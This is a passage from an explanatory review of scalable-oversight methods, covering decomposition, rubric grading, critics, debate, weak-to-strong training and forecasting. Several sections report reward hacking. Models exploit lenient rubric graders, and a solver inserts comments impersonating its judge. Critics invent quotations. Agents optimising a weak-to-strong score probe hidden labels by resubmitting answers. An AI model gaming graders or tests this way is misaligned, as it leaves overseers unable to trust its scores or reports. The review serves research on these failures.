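Bowkis and colleagues add that some subtasks will remain matters of judgement however far one splits the task, such as deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to the safety of another. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in AI safety research.

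### How errors grow

Even very good small judgements can combine into a bad answer. Suppose that each question splits into three, and that this happens at four levels. The tree then contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of containing a new mistake, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹²¹ ≈ 0.30.

| Levels of splitting | Questions in the tree | All right at 1% error | All right at 0.1% error |
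|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 13 | 88% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 40 | 67% | 96% |
| 4 | 121 | 30% | 89% |
| 5 | 364 | 3% | 69% |

The 2018 experiments showed a mild form of this. The combination needed several correct replies from X to get one answer right, so it was always slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than X was on questions one level shallower. X also trains on the combination's answers, including the wrong ones.

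These calculations give the chance that nothing goes wrong, but many questions can be answered correctly despite some errors. If design B saved twice as many hours per pound as design A, a forecast that was 5 percent too high would not change the choice. A single mistake can, however, invalidate a proof.

Mistakes also do less damage if someone can catch them before they spread. In the shortest-path task, the decomposer asked X for the first point on the route and then checked that this point was next to the start. If it wasn't, the decomposer returned a question mark instead of an answer. A check that found and corrected nine mistakes in ten would reduce the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and raise the chance of a perfect tree from 30 to 89 percent. Such checks are easy to design when a wrong answer contradicts something one can look up, but a plausible but wrong passenger forecast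 may not contradict anything.

Another option is to ask three copies of the model each question and take the majority answer. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of a perfect tree would rise to about 96 percent. But the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If half of each copy's mistakes were shared by all three, the chance would rise only to about 54 percent. Using different models or different sources of data would help more than adding copies.

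### Evidence that repeats itself

Shared mistakes are also a problem when every individual answer is reasonable. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a central weakness of current methods for splitting up judgements. They imagine ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe but all rely on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave. Someone who treated the papers as independent evidence would be far too confident that the system is safe.

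Treating repeated evidence as independent can cause a large error even when people judge every result correctly. Suppose that a claim starts at odds of 1 to 100 and that ten results would each double those odds on their own. If the results are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which raises the claim's probability to about 91 percent. If all ten repeat a single observation, they multiply the odds by only 2, and the probability is about 2 percent.

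The transit tree has the same weakness. Estimates of fares, crowding, maintenance costs and time saved may all use the same passenger forecast. Four helpers could each report that design B looks good, and H might count these reports as four pieces of evidence when they are mostly one.

In principle, H could ask a subquestion about what the estimates have in common, like the one in OpenAI's example about how attacks on servers and routers might interact. But H sees only the helpers' answers, which may not mention the forecast. Requiring every answer to list its data and assumptions is a sensible precaution. It will reveal a shared forecast but not a shared bias that no helper knows about, such as one that all copies acquired in training.

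Bowkis and colleagues point out that results may look independent when compared in pairs and still depend on each other as a group. How they depend on each other can also change suddenly. If a new system can do something that several studies had assumed was impossible, the conclusions of those studies fail together.

They discuss several partial remedies. Safety engineers sometimes draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which, and calculate the overall probability from it. Relying on a few key studies would leave fewer connections to work out, but would require trusting whoever selects them. A third idea is to train an agent to replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative studies. Its score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. A high score would show that the new studies had preserved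 those conclusions, but not that the conclusions were right.

The objection is strongest for questions whose parts are uncertain and have to be weighed against each other, which includes most questions in economic policy. It matters much less when the parts form a chain of logic, as in the shortest-path task, because each step follows from the others even though they share a source.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

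Some questions are hard to split but fall between the fields of several experts. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes using what each expert can say with confidence, which is often only that an answer is wrong. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is.

Suppose a company wants to train a model to identify whether an intruder got in through the website, the email system, the remote-access gateway or a supplier's software. For each past intrusion, the company picks one of its four specialists at random and asks whether the intruder came in through that specialist's system. The specialist's reply either identifies the right answer or narrows it to the other three options.

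A model's accuracy can still be estimated from the cases where a specialist said no. If there are K options and the model avoids the ruled-out one in a share q of cases, its estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

When each case has four options, the specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random, so a model's wrong answers should match the ruled-out option a third of the time. If the model chooses the ruled-out option in 10 percent of cases, it must be wrong in about 30 percent. Here q, the share of cases in which the model does not choose that option, is 0.9, so its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70 percent.

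The company has to choose the specialist at random. If it always asked about the least likely way in, the model would rarely choose the ruled-out answer, and its accuracy would look too high. The specialists also have to be reliable. If each of them wrongly ruled out their own system for a fifth of the intrusions that came through it, a model with a true accuracy of 70 percent would appear to be about 59 percent accurate.

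Ruling out one option provides less information than giving the right answer, so with K options and accuracy A, the method needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels to match the precision of ordinary ones. That is about 3.9 times as many for four options at 70 percent accuracy, but 71 times as many for 16 options at 20 percent accuracy. In a test on medical abstracts, the accuracy estimate from ruled-out answers was 68.8 percent, close to the 70.4 percent from ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates were 10.8 percent from ruled-out answers and 19.4 percent from ordinary labels, both with wide margins of error.

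Yin and colleagues also used such estimates to guide an automated search for better ways of organising calls to a language model. The resulting systems beat hand-designed systems on tests of science, mathematics and medical classification. No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the ruled-out answers from known correct ones, so the results show that the mathematics works but not how reliable real specialists would be.

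The method suits diagnosis, where one of a fixed list of answers is right and each answer falls within some specialist's field. It suits transit planning less well. A tunnelling engineer can reject a design because it would flood, but several of the remaining designs may be acceptable, and the formula doesn't determine which is best.

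## Helping judges with grading models, critiques and debate

A person judging a whole answer can also get help from a model. A grading model adds the least to what people already know, because it only applies a standard they set. A critic can add more by pointing out an error the judge would have missed. In a debate, the judge also hears what is wrong with the criticism.

### Grading against a reference answer

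If experts have already written the right answer, a grader only has to decide whether a new answer means the same thing. Programs do this well for numbers but badly for sentences. If the reference answer is "inflation falls", exact matching gives no reward to "prices rise more slowly".

Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained a language model to do the matching for university exam questions in dozens of subjects, including economics, law and medicine. The grader sees the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, and outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reward measures how strongly it leans towards 1:

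reward = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1)),

where P(1) and P(0) are the probabilities it gives to the two verdicts. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a reward of 0.75.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these rewards answered 31.2 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 24.2 percent when the rewards came from exact matching. The grader was trained on the judgments of a model ten times its size, which closely matched people's judgments on a sample of 500 answers. But the larger model also graded the test answers, so some of the gain may reflect its particular errors. In runs with a different training algorithm, an advantage of 3.7 points on the exam questions fell to 1.0 on separate mathematics tests and 2.3 on general reasoning tests.

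Proofs and other long answers are harder to match against a reference answer. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids matching by rewarding reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. This worked as well as automatic checking on mathematics problems with short answers. It can also use proofs, which automatic matching can't, but only if someone has already written a reference proof.

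### Grading against a rubric

When many different answers could be good, a rubric can take the place of the reference answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. A grader decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

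Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

Suppose that two briefs advise a government on raising the state pension age from 66 to 68.

| Criterion | Weight | Brief A | Brief B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States how much the change would save | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
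| Considers people in physically demanding jobs | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Compares another country's reform | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids assuming that everyone affected will keep working | 0.9 | No | Yes |

Brief A scores 2.0/2.9, or about 0.69, and brief B scores 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. A wins even though its savings figure depends on an assumption that counts as a mistake under the rubric. If the last criterion had a weight of 1.1, B would win.

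Gunjal and colleagues also showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single mark out of ten, which worked better overall than adding up weights. To compare this with other ways of marking, they trained models on part of HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and tested them on 1,000 other conversations.

| What the grader had when it gave a mark out of ten | Score after training |
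|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

HealthBench scores answers by rubric, which probably favours models trained with rubrics. But rubric training also helped on a multiple-choice science test, where accuracy was up to 7 percent higher in relative terms than after training on scores given without a rubric.

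The model-written rubrics worked best when the model writing them already had a good answer to draw on. Both kinds of grader apply existing human standards to more cases, but neither supplies a standard that people lack.

### How models exploit rubrics

Training tends to produce outputs that the grader wrongly rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria on which the model had just begun to receive credit and had three leading models check whether it was deserved. The table shows the share of this new credit that all three rejected.

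| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The graders gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied a claim, or made a point related to the right one. For example, a pension brief that mentions roofers in passing might get credit for considering physically demanding jobs. The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

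A better grader cannot make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubrics preferred its answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many criteria give credit for including something, so adding material raises the score even when some of it is wrong. For example, Brief A gets full marks for stating a saving, whatever the figure is.

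*RubricArmor* (2026) describes two remedies. One randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice. The other repairs faulty rubrics before training.

### Critics that search for a flaw

People can often recognise an error they would not have found themselves. For example, someone may read a 40-page costing without noticing that it counts the same saving twice, but confirm the error within a minute once a critic cites the two pages. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The models sometimes invented problems, so people still had to check the critiques. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was also harder to criticise.

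Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a critic alongside the model it criticises. In their test on short biographies, the game works like this:

1. The generator writes a biography.
2. The critic names one fact that it expects to be wrong.
3. A validator, a separate checking program, compares that fact with Wikipedia.
4. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets 1 point and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the generator gets the point.

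The critic gains nothing by objecting to a fact that isn't in the biography. One check can stand in for many because a biography is fully correct only if its weakest claim is correct. In symbols, if R(c) is 1 when the text meets requirement c and 0 when it doesn't, then the text meets every requirement exactly when

min R(c) = 1.

The critic's job is to find the weakest claim in an answer. If 3 of the 27 facts in a biography are wrong, checking one fact at random will find an error only one time in nine.

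Wu and colleagues' method raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model from 65.3 to 88.9 percent, using 77,000 fact checks. Training that checked every fact used 439,000 checks and reached 86.7 percent. Training with an ordinary reward model reached 72.3 percent. Wu and colleagues also trained models to write programs, with the critic proposing test cases likely to make the programs fail. On average, these models did better than models trained with rival methods, while using 9 percent as much training data.

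All of this depends on what the validator can confirm. For a pension brief, it could confirm that a figure doesn't match its source, but not that a forecast for 2060 is wrong. Training would then probably teach the generator to report figures accurately without improving its forecasts.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models debate in front of a human judge. Each model answers a question, and then the two take turns making short statements. The judge decides which model said the most true and useful things, and one model's gain is the other's loss.

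The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of passports, but can now weigh the point.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the best way to win a debate is to tell the truth, and training the models against each other should make them more honest. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting has to be tested. During training, a reward model can judge most of the debates instead of people. After training, users can take a model's first answer without running a debate.

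### Why one disputed step can settle a long argument

Suppose that Alice says a ministry's 1,048,576 payments add up to £9 billion, and Bob says they don't. Alice has to give a total for each half of the list. The judge checks that the two totals add up to £9 billion, and Bob says which one is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, they disagree about a single payment, and the judge looks at the receipt. If the original total was false, at least one of the two totals must be false at every stage, so Bob wins if he can always find it. If the original total was true, an honest Alice can defend every step. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

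They also proved that debate extends what a limited judge can decide. A judge working alone can answer questions in the class P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A judge who checks a solution supplied by someone else can answer questions in the class NP. With perfectly played debates, the judge can answer questions in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

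The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake on the final small question. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect trained models to reach this limit. The judge must also be able to see the disputed fact at the end. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden.

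Their one experiment met this condition. A simple classifier tried to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels while two agents argued for different digits by revealing real pixels. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces the number of steps an honest debater needs from exponential to polynomial, even if the opponent uses exponentially many. But its debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could judge, which gives up much of the advantage of going straight to one disputed step.

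### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Halving works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. Suppose Alice presents a thousand-step calculation with one bad step, and neither debater can tell which step is bad. Bob may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but if he challenges a step at random, he has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, because many are correct.

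This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. It arose without anyone planning it in earlier experiments, according to Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They respond by changing Bob's task:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
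4. They debate that subclaim in the same way until a person can judge what is left.

Bob can now lower his probabilities for many steps instead of having to find the bad one, and Alice loses unless she can show that one of these estimates is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computation than she uses.

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. If Alice's case is a chain of 100 independent steps, each 99.9 percent likely to be right, the whole chain is about 90 percent likely to be right. If Bob puts each step at 99 percent, that falls to 37 percent. Alice is much safer with three independent pieces of evidence, any one of which would prove her point. If each is 90 percent reliable, her claim is 99.9 percent likely to be true, and if each is 80 percent reliable, it is still 99.2 percent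 likely.

The proof that an honest Alice can win requires her to have a stable argument, one in which small changes to the probabilities of subclaims make little difference to the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. If Alice has no stable argument, the method rejects her claim even if it is true, which they regard as erring on the side of safety. This caution is reasonable when deciding whether to accept a piece of code, but less so for a pension reform, because keeping the present pension age could also be a mistake.

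### Experiments with people and weaker models

Experiments have tested judges who lack information and judges who lack skill. According to Elasky and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. The advantage weakened when judges could see the passage, which suggests that debaters helped partly by quoting it. In the same year, a study led by Zachary Kenton had weaker models judge stronger ones on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. Debate had a smaller advantage on these tasks over consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

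Consultancy is sometimes a weak baseline for debate, because many experiments make the adviser defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues let the adviser defend its own answer instead. In their debates, a critic says whether it agrees with the answer and argues for its view. They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

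| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |

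Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two cases without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

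*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate somewhat helped people judge statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Across several experiments, 507 people chose between two statements, for instance about the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers aimed for about half of them to start with a correct belief about the general topic and half with a false one. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser made no significant difference. With roughly 100 people in each experiment, 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's votes raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, although that fall could be due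 to chance.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that judges assessed disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate. Human judges reached 70.1 percent accuracy, and models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent.

Style can sway a verdict even when both sides speak. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression. These tactics shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the culprit. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one language model,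 so the tactics may have less effect in ordinary debates, although training a model to win would also select for tactics that work.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts, and in the debate version a critic received the rest. If six of the eight verdicts were favourable, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

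Without a critic, the judge approved more and more answers while accuracy fell. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90 percent of its answers contained them by 30 percent of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one, and stayed near its peak. Training on the known answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between that and the peak without a critic. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because on a task without known answers nobody can see when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

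The critic had a word limit. In early trials without one, it won almost every time by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations, although letting the solver reply offset much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by another group, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on tasks whose answers can't be checked.

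### Debating a pension reform

One question of this kind is whether raising the pension age from 66 to 68 would leave a country better off in 2060, because the country cannot try both ages. A debate could still settle some of the disputes that the answer depends on.

Suppose Alice says that the reform would save £12 billion a year in pensions. Bob replies that after the last increase in the pension age, a third of the people affected drew a disability benefit that costs about as much as a pension, so the saving is nearer £8 billion. Alice objects that most of them were already drawing the benefit before the old pension age. A judge might accept this, but Bob can point out that without the reform, these people would have moved on to a pension that costs about the same, so the state still saves nothing on them. Once the judge has looked up the share and the two payments, they can check Bob's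 correction with simple arithmetic.

The next dispute may be whether a third of people will still need the benefit in 2045, and no record can answer that.

| Dispute | What a judge can do |
|---|---|
| Does the brief count the same saving twice? | Settle it by comparing two lines of the costing |
| Did the cited study include anyone over 65? | Settle it by reading how the study chose its participants |
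| How many 67-year-olds will be fit to work in 2045? | Compare the forecast with past ones, but not settle it |
| How would employers respond to the reform? | Look at earlier reforms, but not settle it |
| Should a roofer and an accountant retire at the same age? | Nothing as a matter of fact, because this is a choice between values |

For the last dispute, a debate can show who would gain and lose, but someone with the authority to decide has to say how much each group counts. For the forecasts, the debaters can state probabilities that others score once the outcomes are known. If the judge picks a winner today, part of the reward will go to whoever sounds more convincing about 2045. Rewarding only the disputes that the judge can settle avoids this problem but gives the models no reason to forecast well.

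## Training on tasks with known answers and relying on transfer

Developers can train a model on questions whose answers they already have, such as forecasts for last year, and hope that the skill carries over to questions whose answers nobody can score today, such as forecasts for 2045. The true task is the one developers want the model to do. The training task is a related task on which they can score the model, which Bowkis and colleagues call a training proxy.

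In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that learns to predict these results may also learn what drives models' behaviour. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may learn only to predict their results.

Relying on transfer requires three things to be true:

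1. Doing well on the training task reliably indicates doing well on the true task.
2. This link still holds when the model moves from training to real use.
3. The model's performance also survives the move.

Suppose a transit authority trains a model to predict next month's passengers on existing bus routes, and wants it to plan a metro. The first condition fails if good monthly forecasters are no better than others at planning metros. The second fails if good forecasters plan better metros in the cities used for training, but not in a city where most people work from home. The third fails if the model's forecasts get worse in that city. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two, because developers can keep training a model on new data after its release. More bus data would keep the monthly forecasts accurate, but the authority still wouldn't know whether the first condition holds.

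### Easier versions of the same problem

The most obvious training task is an easier version of the target task. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained evaluators on easy problems and used them as reward models on harder ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, writing that models trained to solve easy problems did not necessarily solve hard ones, but reward models could generalise from easy problems to hard ones. Another 2024 study, led by Peter Hase, found that training on easy questions often prepared models for hard ones about as well as training on hard questions did.

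Kordi and colleagues' own results are less encouraging. They used the records of thousands of models on six benchmarks to estimate how hard each question is for models. In their formula, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is two units higher succeeds 88 percent of the time. The researchers divided each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Gains shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test groups grew, and some models ended up worse than before training.

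Difficulty for models also had little relation to difficulty for people, as measured by school grade or experts' ratings. Kordi and colleagues think this may explain the earlier optimism, since many questions that people consider hard are easy for models. It also makes training tasks harder to choose, because people will tend to pick problems they can check, and those problems may not be easier for the model.

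These models learned by imitating given answers, but reinforcement learning seems to transfer better. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), every training method except plain imitation improved performance on problems harder than those in training, and group relative policy optimisation did best. Transfer was more difficult when the same procedure appeared in a different form. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports gains of up to 12.1 percent in mathematics from a method that needs labels only for easy examples, which make up a tenth of the data. Training on mathematics also improved the models' answers in biology, chemistry and physics.

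The range of difficulty in the training tasks also matters. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) found that models could solve problems more complex than any in training if the training set included simple examples. They failed without simple examples, but also when all the examples were very simple. In one test in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training a small agent on hard tasks beat training it on easy ones by 8.7 points, and in most cases the best order was easy tasks first, then hard ones. *POPE* (2026) reports that when easy and hard problems are mixed, a model may improve on the easy ones while its progress on the hard ones stalls.

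A model can also learn a good method on familiar tasks but not use it on new ones. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) trained a model on puzzles about functions that transform strings of letters. The model learned to work through familiar puzzles step by step, but used worse strategies when the puzzles had new functions and longer strings.

For a transit planner, the easy cases might be timetable changes, whose effects show within weeks, and the intermediate cases might be new bus routes, whose effects show within a year or two. A hard case, such as a new metro, also changes where people live and where firms open offices. Timetable changes rarely do, so a model trained on them would have few examples of one of the main effects it needs to predict.

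### Labels from a weaker supervisor

Another possibility is to train on the true task with labels that are partly wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied this using a small model in place of a human supervisor. The small model labels examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The researchers also train another copy of the larger model on correct answers and use its score as the ceiling for the student's.

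The usual measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 70 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

A student can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot in pre-training, and the labels only have to point it towards the right knowledge. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves in a simplified mathematical model that this effect depends on pre-training.

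Transfer also depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If a supervisor mislabels one example in five at random, the student can't predict which, so the correct answer remains its best guess. But if the supervisor marks down every physics paper that doubts the aether, the student can learn that rule instead. On a hard-to-supervise task, people's mistakes are systematic by definition, so the main danger is that the student will imitate them. Burns and colleagues examined how far students imitate such mistakes. On most of their language datasets, students did better with an extra training term that rewarded confidence in their own predictions.

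In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, optimise PGR (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents were given a half-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

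The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions repeatedly and see the PGR each time, so some changed their answer to a single question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden label. On programming tasks, agents ran the code to find out whether it worked and ignored the supervisor. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the cases they detected, but even an honest agent could try many variants on the same test questions, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

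Tests on other data are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, and the programming score was twice what methods designed by people had achieved. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, the gain was half a point, which could be chance.

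A sequel, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked in new situations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They could outperform ideas from 28 experienced researchers, although each researcher had at most eight hours and one attempt.

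A high PGR can be misleading for a reward model. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained students to judge which replies were more helpful or less harmful, then tested them on other datasets for the same judgment. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5 percent on its own dataset, but its score for transfer to another was slightly negative. PGR can be this large when the supervisor is already almost as good as the ceiling. For example, if the supervisor scores 60.0 and the ceiling is 60.1, a student that scores 61.5 has a PGR of 1,500 percent for a gain of 1.5 points.

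Le and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping the student's internal representations close to those it had before training. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. However, one student trained this way beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on its own dataset but did 2.61 points worse on another.

Anthropic hopes a method that works across many subjects could train models to evaluate work that is hard to score. But nobody could calculate the PGR on that work, because measuring both the student's score and the ceiling requires correct answers.

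### Questions about the past

A forecast made in 2016 about 2026 took ten years to score. A developer can now give a language model the same question and score its answer immediately, as long as the outcome isn't in the model's training data. That data ends at a certain date, so the model can forecast events that happened later rather than recall them.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into questions such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a given date. Filtering reduced 745,000 draft questions to 52,183. They avoided yes-or-no questions, because bad reasoning gets half of those right by luck. The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is correct, and its score is

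1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

An answer given with 80 percent confidence scores 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. If the model states confidence q and its true chance of being right is p, the expected score is 2pq − q², which is highest when the model reports its true chance, q = p. But that best expected score is p², which is only 0.01 for a question with a 10 percent chance of success, so the model gains little reward from attempting hard questions. Rewarding only correct answers made its probabilities less accurate, so the researchers combined that reward with the confidence-based score. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models on questions from May to August 2025.

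Turtel and colleagues used 100,000 yes-or-no questions, 90,000 of them synthetic. Their best system, which combined seven training runs, had a Brier score of 0.190. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In simulated bets at market prices, the system earned $52, a 10 percent return.

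*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also trained the search for evidence. Its agent looked up information for more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and its reward depended on the forecast that followed. Calibration improved by 30 to 40 percent, while the number of searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 questions, the agent effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 on a version of the Brier score, but cost about a twentieth as much to run.

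This method has three important limits when used for long-term policy. The first is that answers can leak to the model. Search engines can return articles updated after the event, and a question's wording may give the answer away. When Chandak and colleagues left such hints in, training made the model worse at forecasting. They gave the model only archived news from at least a month before each question resolved. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) goes further by testing its model, which finished training by 25 August 2026, only on markets that opened on or after 31 August.

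Leaks also limit how far ahead a model can practise forecasting. If a model is trained on news up to 2025, its training data already contains the outcomes of most forecasts from 2016. Ten-year practice questions would need a model trained only on text from before 2016, and there is much less of that text.

Thousands of questions may cover only one period of history. Chandak and colleagues' training questions all resolved between January 2024 and April 2025. If the model's errors on any two questions had a correlation of 0.01, then 52,183 questions would measure its average error about as precisely as 100 independent ones. Questions from a period of low inflation may also teach a model little about forecasting in a crisis.

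Finally, a model that predicts outcomes accurately may still be wrong about the effects of an action. Cities tend to build metro lines where they expect growth, so a model trained on their histories could correctly predict growth that would have happened without the line, and mislead a planner who used it to choose a route. Training on questions about randomised trials avoids this problem, and predicting the results of laboratory experiments is a similar task, but few trials or experiments involve metro lines.

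### The dispute over transfer

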